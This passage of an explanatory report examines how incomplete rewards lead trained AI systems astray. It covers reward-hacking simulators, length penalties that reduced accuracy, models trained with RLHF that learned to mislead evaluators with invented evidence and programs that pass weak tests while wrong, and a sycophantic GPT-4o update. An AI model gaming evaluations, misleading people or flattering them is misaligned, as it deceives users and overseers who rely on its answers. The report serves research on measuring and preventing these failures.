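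Asiaee and colleagues also express both factors as shares of variance, following Cinelli and Hazlett, so that researchers can compare a hidden trait with recorded ones measured in other units. In their simulations, the bounds contained the true effect as often as intended and were conservative when the model was wrong. Separating the two factors helps because a developer may be able to measure one of them. For example, a short survey could show how many users are beginners, even if nobody knows how much less they benefit.

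### An index of neglected qualities

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, try to predict which qualities of an AI system's work will suffer before anyone deploys it. They adapt a 1991 economic theory in which workers shift their effort towards the tasks that their employer can measure. The argument starts from five axioms:

- The quality of the work has at least two dimensions.
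- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than people care about.
- The system's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The system has limited resources to divide among the dimensions.
- When the system can combine tools, a fixed fraction of the possible pairs each add a new dimension of quality.

They also assume that the system behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of qualities, with diminishing returns to effort on each. Let w be the weight that people give a quality and r its weight in the reward. Let λ be the extent to which the evaluation drives behaviour, as opposed to aims that the system has already absorbed. The distortion index is then

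D = λ × (r ÷ w) + (1 − λ)

for a quality that the evaluation covers, and 1 − λ for one that it doesn't. Wang and Huang suggest estimating r from the reward model itself, w from experts or user studies, and λ by comparing how the system behaves with and without evaluation.

Suppose that accuracy, pleasantness and the later effect on the user matter equally, with w = 1 for each, but the reward gives them weights of 1.4, 3 and 0. If λ is 0.5, the index is 1.2 for accuracy, 2.0 for pleasantness and 0.5 for the later effect. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, accuracy gets 25% of the effort, pleasantness 70% and the later effect 4%, although each should get a third.

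This example contradicts the paper's corollary that a quality with an index above 1 gets too much effort. Accuracy has an index of 1.2 and still gets too little, because most of the limited effort goes to pleasantness. The index is therefore informative only when compared with the indices of other qualities. The paper's central proposition, that a quality outside the evaluation never gets more effort than it should, does hold. But all such qualities have the same index, so the index can't show which of them will suffer most. Some may suffer little, as Wang and Huang acknowledge, if effort on a measured quality also improves them.

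The paper has no experiments. Wang and Huang point out that the index fits two familiar faults, flattery and padding, but researchers had documented both before the theory existed. A more demanding test would be whether giving the same model more tools makes its unevaluated qualities worse, as they predict. Under the fifth axiom, if a fifth of all pairs of tools interact, 10 tools create at least 19 dimensions of quality and 100 tools at least 1,090. A developer who evaluates one dimension per tool would then cover at most 53% of the dimensions with 10 tools and at most 9% with 100.

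### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Reward models tend to favour long answers, so developers often add a penalty for length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested what else such a penalty changes. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against an openly available reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (units of text somewhat shorter than a word). They trained four copies at each setting, then tested them on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and factual questions without answer options from TriviaQA. For each TriviaQA answer, the model also had to state how confident it was.

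| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right. The penalty shortened answers as intended, and a developer who checked only MMLU would have seen nothing wrong. Training without the penalty left accuracy and calibration about where they had been, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that it discouraged hedging, which takes up tokens and already tends to get lower scores from reward models. They use the term reward bias substitution for cases like this, where correcting one bias redirects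 the optimisation towards another.

Most of the damage, however, was to accuracy. The gap between the model's average confidence and its accuracy was 19 percentage points wider with the strongest penalty than with none, and a drop in accuracy accounted for 15 of those points. The model's confidence also became less reliable for telling which of its answers were right. The strongest penalty saved 34 tokens per answer, so it was worthwhile only for somebody willing to lose more than 0.44 points of TriviaQA accuracy for each token saved.

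The 41% accuracy figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%, and the experiment used only one model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure whether the penalty led to more refusals, or check directly whether the reward model's tendency to score confident answers higher was responsible.

They found no significant change in sycophancy, although a link with length is plausible. A separate analysis covered 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, so a length penalty could favour flattery in some other system.

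### Why tests on fixed answers miss the change

Developers commonly check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the developer knows the true value of every answer in the set.

In the proof, an answer has three features, which we can call length, confidence and true quality. The original reward is their sum, and the correction removes length. The test answers are the same in every case, and their three features are uncorrelated. The developer then uses the reward to train one of four base policies, which differ only in how the features are correlated in their answers.

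If the features are normally distributed and training uses a KL penalty of strength τ, training shifts each feature's average by its covariance with the reward, divided by τ. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average confidence by −Cov(length, confidence)/τ. The change in true quality follows the same rule. The table sets τ and all the standard deviations to 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
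|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Any test on the fixed answers gives the same result in all four cases, because the answers, rewards and true values are identical. The outcome depends on correlations within the base policy's answers, which the test set doesn't contain. The name "substitution" fits the table loosely, since confidence falls in the third row and the definition counts movement in either direction. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5 instead.

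A second theorem shows that a developer can tell the four cases apart by comparing the answers of two policies, one trained before the correction and one after. The proof is short because the average changes in quality and in the other features define the cases. Applying the theorem is harder, because somebody has to judge the true quality of the policies' answers and list every feature that might have changed. The developer can rule out substitution only among the listed features.

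If the fixed answers come from the base policy, the developer can get around the impossibility result by using the probability ratio L to reweight them and estimate the trained policy's averages. Like the earlier bounds, this estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the base policy rarely gives.

Lamparth and colleagues also tested a published correction for length bias on five reward models. Across all prompts, it reduced the average absolute correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n chooses between answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average absolute correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. On a set of mathematics problems, selecting answers with one of the corrected reward models lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

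Tests on fixed answers are still informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n selection and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. But such a test can't establish that a correction worked. Of the 30 published corrections they reviewed, five reduced true quality in at least one setting. Another twelve improved it on the trained policy's own answers, but the published results included too little about other features to rule out a side effect. For the remaining thirteen, true quality on the trained policy's own answers wasn't measured.

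## What happened when the missing consideration was measured?

Researchers who build a simulator can specify everything that counts, train a policy on a reward that omits part of it, and score the policy on both the full objective and the incomplete reward. They know how much the omitted part matters because they chose its weight, so they only have to measure how much training changes that part. Experiments with people and OpenAI's account of a faulty ChatGPT update are less exact but closer to a developer's real situation.

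### A pandemic agent that ignores politics

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine faulty rewards for simulators of road traffic, a pandemic, diabetes treatment and an Atari game. In the pandemic simulator, which uses data from Austin, Texas, an agent decides each day whether to tighten, relax or keep restrictions on social contact. The true objective counts public health, the economy and the political cost of the restrictions, but the faulty reward omits the political cost.

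Larger neural networks trained on the proxy imposed strict rules sooner than smaller ones. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the larger networks scored better on the proxy. But they imposed the rules while hospitals still looked quiet, which the true objective penalizes as politically damaging, and the true reward fell sharply once the networks passed a certain size.

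The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those the fall was sudden, so a developer who extrapolated from small networks would have had little warning. In the other four cases, the true reward did not fall. For example, one proxy in the Atari game Riverraid rewarded a plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, although the true objective was the game's score. Larger networks shot less often, but their scores still rose because they survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints.

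In the diabetes simulator, the result depends on which objective is taken as the true one. Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for reducing a patient's health risk and took the patient's expected costs as the true objective. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. At the study's assumed prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger networks' treatment cost more overall, so it must have used more than 4,200 extra units for each visit it prevented. Many patients would still prefer it, because the price of an emergency visit doesn't include the danger of a severe drop in blood sugar. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same simulator with a proxy that prioritizes the cost of insulin, and take the patient's health as the true objective.

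Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful policies without using the true reward, by comparing each policy's choices of action with those of a trusted policy. Given one harmful and one acceptable policy, a good detector would nearly always place the harmful one further from the trusted policy. In the pandemic simulator, the average distance did this for only 45% or 60% of such pairs, depending on the formula, while guessing would achieve 50%. The range of distances within a run did it for 88%. These rates are imprecise because there were only 13 policies, six of them harmful. No detector worked well in every simulator. The amount a policy has changed can put an upper limit on the loss, but it predicts the actual loss poorly.

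### Training with and without a restraint

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies in the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulators with and without a penalty for moving away from the base policy. They added a language-model task, in which a 70-million-parameter reward model supplied the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one stood in for the true objective. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where a higher value is better (−10 is better than −12).

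| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Best penalty | Trained on the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |

Training without a penalty produced worse results than the base policy in every task. In the traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true objective is short journeys. The agent stopped its car on the slip road, so the many cars on the motorway never had to slow down for merging traffic, but everyone behind it waited indefinitely.

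With the best penalty, the trained policies beat the base policy in every task. In traffic and diabetes treatment, they achieved 84% and 86% of the improvement that training on the true objective produced. In the pandemic task, they achieved only 21%.

However, Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best penalty using the true reward, which a developer doesn't have. In the pandemic simulator, the best penalty had a strength of 0.12. At a strength of 0.006, the same penalty led to a true reward of −58.08, which is worse than with no penalty, although the runs varied greatly. The choice of strength mattered less for the language model, where a chi-squared penalty beat the base policy at every strength they tried from 0.0008 to 0.08. A KL penalty did so only at 0.025 and 0.08.

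As a further check on the language models, Laidlaw and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare each trained model's answers with the base policy's. The median run won 52.8% of its comparisons with the chi-squared penalty and 51.5% with the KL penalty, but one of the five KL runs won only 12%. The larger reward model is an imperfect measure of what people want. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on it directly because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

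Their table of results covers true rewards but not the matching gains in the proxy, so it gives no break-even weights. The traffic experiments help explain why the correlation r in the bounds must come from the right base policy. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between average speed and the true reward on policies in training and found it was negative. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for a policy that imitated human drivers, who rarely stop permanently on a slip road. In most of Pan and colleagues' other simulators, the correlation was positive, but the true reward could still fall.

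### The same omission under four kinds of training

Liu and colleagues published both the proxy and the true reward for the pandemic simulator, which makes a break-even calculation possible. Their true reward is the proxy plus a political term with a weight of 10, so subtracting the proxy from the true reward leaves the weighted political term. The base policy scores the same on both rewards, so its political term is zero.

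They compared four methods. Two used Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared penalty, one of them with a more thoroughly trained network to estimate how far the policy had moved. The other two trained against the worst objective that fits an assumed correlation with the proxy. One of these considered all such objectives, and the other considered only those built from a list of known features.

| Training method | Change in proxy | Change in political term | Break-even weight | Change in true reward |
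|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared penalty | +1.40 | −2.23 | 6.3 | −0.83 |
| Same penalty, better estimate | +0.95 | 0 | none | +0.95 |
| Worst case, all objectives | +1.00 | 0 | none | +1.00 |
| Worst case, listed features | +6.08 | −3.97 | 15.3 | +2.11 |

With the chi-squared penalty, the political term fell by 0.223 for each unit of its weight, so a weight of 6.3 would have cancelled the gain of 1.40. The actual weight is 10, so the political loss outweighed the gain. The method with listed features had an even larger political loss, but it gained so much elsewhere that cancelling the benefit would have taken a weight of 15.3. The other two policies had no political loss, so no weight could have made them harmful.

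Knowing the weight in advance would not have been enough to identify the harmful policy. All four methods raised the proxy, and the one that raised it most also did best on the true objective. The results differed because each method changed the omitted component by a different amount, which nobody knew until the researchers measured it.

### Worst cases and actual results

Liu and colleagues also calculated the worst-case bound for these policies and for others in four more tasks: traffic, diabetes treatment, a language model and a robot that waters tomatoes. For these four methods, they report 16 combinations of method and task. The worst case was a loss in all 16, but the true reward rose in every one except the chi-squared penalty in the pandemic simulator.

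Keeping the base policy has a worst case of zero because nothing changes, so a developer who relied on the bound alone would have rejected all 16 policies, including the 15 that were improvements. In the pandemic simulator, the bound did rank the harmful policy last of the four, with a worst case of −5.3 million standard deviations. But the next lowest, at −4.5 million, was for a policy that was an improvement, so the bound didn't clearly separate the harmful policy from the beneficial ones.

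Compared with the chi-squared penalty, training against the worst case raised the worst-case bound from −19,600 to −268 in traffic, from −27.5 to −1.7 in diabetes treatment and from −1.8 to −0.1 for the language model. But it led to a lower true reward than the penalty did in traffic, in tomato watering and for the language model. Someone who thinks the omitted component is unlikely to be the worst possible one might reasonably prefer the chi-squared penalty in those three settings.

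The sizes of these figures are less trustworthy than their order. No quantity can move by more than √χ² standard deviations, and each published worst case implies a value for χ². In the diabetes and language-model tasks, the published true gains exceed this limit, so some of the estimates must be wrong or on different scales.

For the method with listed features, the worst case in the pandemic simulator was a gain of 0.65 when the list matched the proxy. When Liu and colleagues added political cost to the list, the worst case became a loss of 0.17. The first figure was reassuring because it left out political cost, as the reward had. The policy was good in this case despite the worst-case loss.

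Assuming a lower correlation, r, produced a worse policy in the pandemic simulator. Worst-case training with an r of 0.7 improved the true reward from −12.01 to −11.01, but with an r of 0.3 the true reward dropped to −19.27. A developer might expect the lower r to be more cautious, because it allows for more ways in which the proxy could mislead. But the worst case for the policy trained with an r of 0.3 was a loss of about 70,000 standard deviations, far below the zero that the base policy guarantees, so the training had failed to find a cautious policy even though one was available.

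### Answers that convinced the evaluators

The true objective is harder to measure in studies with people, but researchers can check the answers to some questions. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Using the passage and the model's argument, 35 readers had three minutes to decide whether the model had picked the right one of two answers. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

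One version of the question-answering model learned from a general reward model, fitted to votes on a public website where people compare chatbots. The other learned from a reward model fitted to judgements of this specific task. The programming model was rewarded only for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because the students relied heavily on simple tests. In each case, approval rose after training while correctness barely changed.

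| | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

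These figures allow a break-even calculation. The approval rate plus the error rate counts every wrongly approved answer twice and every correct answer once, whether the evaluator approved or rejected it. The share of all answers that evaluators wrongly approved is therefore

(approval + error − correctness) ÷ 2

If we assume that training left correctness unchanged, the general reward raised the share of question-answering responses that were wrong but approved by 8.4 percentage points, and the share that were right and approved by 1.0. For someone who acts on every answer they approve, training did net harm if acting on a wrong answer does more than 0.12 times as much harm as acting on a right one does good. In the other two cases, there was no gain to cancel. With the task-specific reward, wrongly approved answers rose by 10.8 points and rightly approved ones fell by 4.8. In programming,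 almost all of the rise in approval came from programs that didn't work.

The omitted component was correctness, and its weight was clear from the start because the whole purpose of the answers was to be correct. The only unknown was how correctness would change. A developer who knew how well approval tracked correctness would have had some warning. Wen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.49 between the two for programs, so a linear fit on approval leaves 76% of the variance in correctness unexplained. If the same correlation held among the base policy's programs and scores were normally distributed, the chi-squared bound would stop guaranteeing an improvement when selecting the best of about five draws.

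The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators had not become lazier. But its programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so the students had to rely on their tests. Wrong programs from the base policy typically failed the first test a student wrote, while wrong programs from the trained model could pass every test the student wrote. The question-answering model became better at inventing evidence and keeping its arguments consistent. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward was the cause.

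Researchers dispute how far these results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't question the general idea that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. If they are right about the bugs, the error rates show what a badly built reward can do but don't indicate how often a normal one does it.

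### Ratings before and after the consequences

The missing consideration can also be something that happens after the rating. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, *RLHS*, it was whether the purchase suited the shopper. There was little doubt about how much this mattered, because people use a shopping assistant to get a suitable product. The developer only needed to find out how much suitability had changed, and could measure that by waiting to see how the purchase turned out.

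Cheng and colleagues' 2026 experiment on flattering chatbots is a harder case because nobody knew beforehand how much an approving chatbot would reduce people's willingness to repair a conflict, and because people can disagree about how much that willingness should count even after the effect has been measured.

The break-even weights were 0.08 for the shopping assistant and 0.94 for the chatbot, but they are in different units. If we express each change as a fraction of its scale's length, and assume that the shopping ratings ran from 1 to 5, the shopping figure becomes about 0.04. The chatbot figure stays at 0.94 because both of its scales had seven points. The case against the shopping assistant trained on immediate feedback is therefore strong for almost any set of values, while the case against the flattering chatbot depends much more on what one thinks a good conversation is for.

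### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025, despite some expert testers' doubts. It had not measured how sycophantic the model had become or assigned sycophancy a weight in the release decision. OpenAI says it had discussed the risk for some time and had research under way, but had not made sycophancy an explicit part of the hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about changes in the model's tone and style.

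OpenAI reports that, besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. It later concluded that its automated tests had not been broad or deep enough, and that its user trial lacked the right signals. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows language models closely, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the tests and the trial over the testers' impressions.

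A larger trial of the same kind would not have corrected the mistake, because flattery was part of what users liked. Rare harms would also have been hard to detect. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the update had seriously harmed one in 10,000 of them in a week (an invented rate), it would have harmed 50,000 people. A trial with 5,000 users would still have had about a 61% chance of including none of those harmed.

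OpenAI described both the benefit and the harm without giving figures, so nobody can calculate a break-even weight from its accounts. The calculation would require knowing how much user approval rose and how much the model's rate of agreeing with people when it shouldn't have changed. OpenAI would also need to decide how many satisfied users could make up for one whom the model encouraged to do something rash.

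The changes that followed mostly concerned measurement. OpenAI promised to revise its training and the model's standing instructions to reduce sycophancy, let more users test models before release, and expand its evaluations to look for other problems. The journalist Carl Franzen reported that faults in behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release, and that the company would give more weight to qualitative feedback. This allows a tester's unease to count before anyone has measured the problem. As in the bail study, though, a company can test specifically only for a consideration that somebody has identified.

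## Which of these figures could be reported with a trained model?

OpenAI had not measured sycophancy when it released the update that made its model flatter users, so it couldn't have calculated a break-even weight. But a developer without that measurement can still measure how far the reward has risen and how far the model has moved from its starting point. Those two numbers are enough to calculate a break-even share. The table compares this with eight other figures that a developer might publish with a model, using numbers from earlier examples where there are any.

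| Figure | Data needed | Does the developer have them? | What the developer could write | When it is uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even weight | Changes in the score and in a named consideration | Only if somebody has measured the consideration | The gain disappears if a point of willingness to repair is worth more than 0.94 points of rated quality | Nobody has measured the consideration |
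| Break-even share | z and χ² | z is easy to get, χ² often isn't | Users gained on average if the reward misses less than 43% of the variance in what matters | After strong training, when it is close to zero |
| KL-based break-even size | z and the KL divergence | Usually | A normally distributed consideration must vary at least 0.92 times as much as the score to cancel the gain | The harm is rare and extreme |
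| Largest probability ratio | The selection rule | For best-of-n, yes | No harm became more than 16 times as common | The harm was already common, or training sets no cap |
| Robustness value for a feature the reward model favours | Ratings and recorded features of answers | Yes, but it takes an extra regression | Hidden factors must explain 9.5% of the remaining variance in both the feature and the ratings to explain the preference away | The ratings themselves leave something out |
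| E-value | Approval rates for two kinds of answer that users were not randomly given | Often | A hidden factor with both associations below 2.2 can't explain the higher approval of numbered answers | The developer randomised the answers, or the objective is incomplete |
| Resilience probability | Outcomes for old answers, scores for new ones | Rarely | Users lost out in a given percentage of simulations | The result depends mainly on the assumed distortions |
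| Multiple of a measured component | A separate score for each part of the reward | Yes, but it takes a rerun for each part | A consideration 1.2 times as strong as harmlessness could cancel the gain | The missing consideration behaves unlike the measured ones |
| Sign-preservation radius | The reward model's internal features | Yes, during training | The reward model's weights must change by this much before training pushes an answer the other way | The features contain no trace of the consideration |

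The E-value and the robustness value are better suited to the preference data than to the trained policy. The robustness value of 9.5% in the table assumes 10,000 ratings and a t-value of 10 for the feature. A t-value that large makes chance a very unlikely explanation for the preference, but fairly modest hidden factors could still explain it.

The break-even share, the KL-based size and the largest ratio apply even to considerations nobody has thought of, but they can give very different impressions of the same model. The KL-based size is z ÷ √(2 × KL). For the ideal KL-penalised policy with normally distributed scores, it equals 1 however hard the developer trains. But if such a policy has a measured gain of 3, its χ² is about 8,100 and its break-even share is only 0.11%. A developer who published only the KL-based size would be assuming that the missing consideration has no extreme values,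 which nobody can check.

### How easily could a training step go the other way?

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) introduces the sign-preservation radius. In the training it studies, the developer draws several answers to each prompt and scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, so an error that flips an advantage's sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

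A typical reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, its features, and adds them up with weights to get the score. Changing the weights by a given amount can change an answer's advantage by at most that amount times the distance between the answer's features and the group's average features. The smallest change that could flip the sign is therefore

radius = |advantage| ÷ distance from the group's average features

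Suppose two answers each have an advantage of 0.6, but one is at a distance of 3 and the other at 12, so their radii are 0.2 and 0.05. Ono and colleagues multiply each advantage by 1 − ε/radius, where ε is the size of error they want to guard against. With ε = 0.04, the first answer keeps 80% of its influence on training and the second keeps 20%. On two standard tasks, this adjustment reduced reward hacking and did better than rival methods in most comparisons.

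The radius is useful inside a training run but would be a poor figure to publish. Doubling every score doubles the radius without changing the order of the answers. Dividing it by the overall size of the weights would fix this and give a number between 0 and 1. A more serious weakness is that the radius covers only mistakes in the weights. If the features contain nothing about whether a user later made peace with a friend, no change of weights can account for it.

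A large radius can even accompany bad behaviour. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) trains agents to discount rewards when value estimates or simulated annotators disagree, and uses a similar radius to compare methods. Singha reports that a standard training method, which exploited faulty rewards more often, had the larger radius. But in the same passage, Singha describes the standard method's decisions as flipping sooner, so the finding is hard to interpret. It could still be true, because an answer that the reward model badly overrates has a large advantage, which is hard to reverse.

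### Estimating z, KL and chi-squared

To estimate z, a developer samples answers to the same prompts from both policies and scores them. The developer needs several base-policy answers to each prompt to estimate the standard deviation within prompts. For best-of-16 with normally distributed scores, 1,000 prompts and one answer from each policy per prompt give a standard error of about 0.04 and a 95% interval of 1.70 to 1.84 for the measured gain.

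The KL divergence is almost as easy. A language model gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it, so the log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. The developer samples answers from the trained policy, calculates this sum under both policies and averages the difference. The training objective that Ono and colleagues describe includes the KL divergence, so developers who train this way already estimate it, unless they set the penalty to zero.

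A logged figure may still be the wrong one. Some training software may record an average per token, so a logged figure of 0.02 nats would mean 10 nats over a 500-token answer. The software may also measure the distance from the model at the start of the latest training run rather than from the base policy.

The same sample can in principle estimate χ², which is the average of the probability ratio L under the trained policy, minus 1, but a few answers with enormous ratios can dominate that average. Suppose a policy has a KL divergence of 10 nats, and log L is normally distributed, as it is for the ideal KL-penalised policy with normal scores. A sample of 1,000 answers then estimates the KL divergence to within about 0.3 nats. But χ² is about 485 million, and half of it comes from answers so rare that the trained policy gives one of them only about once in 260,000 attempts.

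The sample would almost certainly contain none of those answers. More often than not, its estimate of χ² would be less than a quarter of the true value. Because χ² is in the denominator of the break-even share, underestimating it makes the share look too large, and nothing in the sample would reveal the error. The problem is much milder after weak training. With a KL divergence of 1.56 nats, half of the average comes from the top 4% of answers, and a sample of 1,000 would include about 40 of them.

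Best-of-n avoids the difficulty, because the formula gives an upper limit on χ² without any sampling. For other methods, a developer can use the KL divergence to calculate an upper limit on the break-even share and publish it, labelled as an upper limit.

The developer must also state how it samples tokens from both policies. Many systems exclude tokens below some probability cut-off. If the base policy uses such a cut-off, it may give zero probability to some of the trained policy's answers, which would make χ² infinite.

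### A sample report

A developer of the best-of-16 assistant could publish the following statement. It assumes normally distributed scores and uses the invented harmlessness test from the earlier discussion of benchmarks.

> Choosing the best of 16 answers raised the average reward-model score by 1.77 standard deviations over single answers from the base model (95% interval 1.70 to 1.84, from 1,000 prompts). The chi-squared divergence is at most 7.26. No answer became more than 16 times as likely, so a harm that the base model causes in one of every 100,000 answers could now occur in up to one in 6,250. Users were better off on average if, across the base model's answers to the same prompt, the score has a correlation of at least 0.78 with everything that matters to them. This threshold uses the lower end of the interval and corresponds to a break-even share of 40%, but the actual correlation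 is unknown. The reward leaves out how advice turns out once users act on it, whether users come to depend on the assistant, and effects on other people, none of which the developer has measured. When the developer left harmlessness out of the reward as a test, harmlessness fell by 0.51 standard deviations. In the worst case, a missing consideration 1.2 times as strong as harmlessness, and related to the reward in the same way, could cancel the gain.

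The break-even share is not a probability, so the developer must not describe the assistant as 60% safe or put the chance of harm at 40%. If the developer later estimates the correlation from ratings that people give immediately, it must not imply that the estimate covers later effects. The figures also hold only for prompts like those in the test.

Presenting 40% as a sign of a good reward would be just as wrong. With normally distributed scores, every best-of-16 assistant has a break-even share of about 43%, whether its reward model tracks users' interests closely or just prefers longer answers, because the share depends on how hard the developer selected. Only evidence about the correlation can show whether the reward was good enough to justify selecting that hard.

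### What happened when medical researchers published E-values

Some medical researchers have published a figure like this, called the E-value. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, found 87 papers published up to the end of 2018 that reported a total of 516 E-values for their own data. Only 14 of the papers concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main findings.

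The size of the E-value seems to have had little influence on that judgement. The median was 1.88 where researchers thought confounding was likely to affect the result and 1.82 where they thought it unlikely. Only 19 of the 87 papers compared their E-values with the strength of confounders expected in their field. Calculating an E-value did at least make researchers mention unmeasured confounding. Blum and colleagues also looked at 69 papers without E-values from the same journal issues, and 52 of those did not comment on it at all.

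Some researchers have treated an E-value above a set threshold as evidence of causality. *Geotemporospatial and causal inference epidemiological analysis of US survey*, a study of cannabis and birth defects, describes values above 1.25 as generally indicating a causal effect. By the formula, a risk ratio of only 1.05 gives an E-value above 1.25. *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists and advanced liver outcomes in type 2 diabetes* gives an E-value of 1.63 but warns readers not to treat it as evidence of causality.

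#### Too reassuring or too alarming?

Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019), in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, object that calculating E-values automatically may give researchers an excuse not to think seriously about confounding. They also argue that a high E-value may be falsely reassuring, because dozens of weak confounders could together explain a result. Sander Greenland, by contrast, worries that a low E-value may be too alarming. Unmeasured factors are often related to factors that researchers have already adjusted for, such as age and sex, so little confounding may remain.

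Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, show that both worries can be justified at once. They used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study whether people who took certain anti-inflammatory painkillers were more likely to get a psychiatric diagnosis later. They assumed that 14 recorded characteristics were the only confounders, then pretended some of them were unrecorded.

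With no adjustment, the risk ratio was 1.24 and its E-value was 1.79. Together, the 14 characteristics had far stronger associations than that, 261 with the diagnosis and at least 9.9 with taking the painkillers. By Ding and VanderWeele's formula, the true ratio could have been as low as 0.13, which would mean that the painkillers were highly protective. Yet adjusting for all 14 lowered the ratio only to 1.15. After adjustment for the five most influential characteristics, the remaining bias was below 1%, but by the formula, the true ratio could still have been as low as 0.70.

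The worst case was so far from the truth because the two strengths compare the most extreme combinations of characteristics, which hardly any patients have. Chi-squared bounds can be just as pessimistic. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, these bounds included a loss for all 16 policies, although 15 of the policies were improvements.

#### VanderWeele's replies

Critics also point out that an E-value is just the risk ratio in another form and uses no information about actual confounders. VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019), in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, accept that it adds no new information but argue that few people can do the conversion in their heads. They imagine two studies that both find a risk ratio of 1.18, with lower confidence limits of 1.04 and 1.12. Most readers would treat the two findings as about equally strong. The E-values for those limits are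 1.24 and 1.49, and confounders strong enough to reach the second value are noticeably rarer.

They respond to the problem of many confounders by arguing that the strength remaining after adjustment is what matters. They add that researchers can imagine sorting people into a few broad groups instead of comparing the most extreme individuals, which might remove nearly all of the bias with much weaker associations. If a study lacks data on several strong confounders, they think researchers should probably look for better data. Sjölander and Greenland reply that few researchers could guess how strong such imaginary groupings would be, and that most studies have many unmeasured confounders, but they accept the E-value as a quick check when only one known confounder is a concern.

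An assistant's reward nearly always omits many things, so the objection about numerous weak factors applies to it. For best-of-16, an uncorrelated component must vary 0.87 times as much as the score to cancel the gain. Ten unrelated omissions that each vary only 0.28 times as much would together reach that threshold, so a developer who considers them one at a time could dismiss them all and be wrong about their combined effect.

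#### Rules for reporting

VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, agree that researchers have misused the figure, noting that 33 of the 87 papers gave an E-value for the estimate but not for the confidence interval. They recommend that researchers always give both, discuss specific confounders they may have missed, and compare the E-value with the strength of measured factors. The sample report follows these recommendations by using the lower end of the interval, listing what the reward leaves out, and including the harmlessness test.

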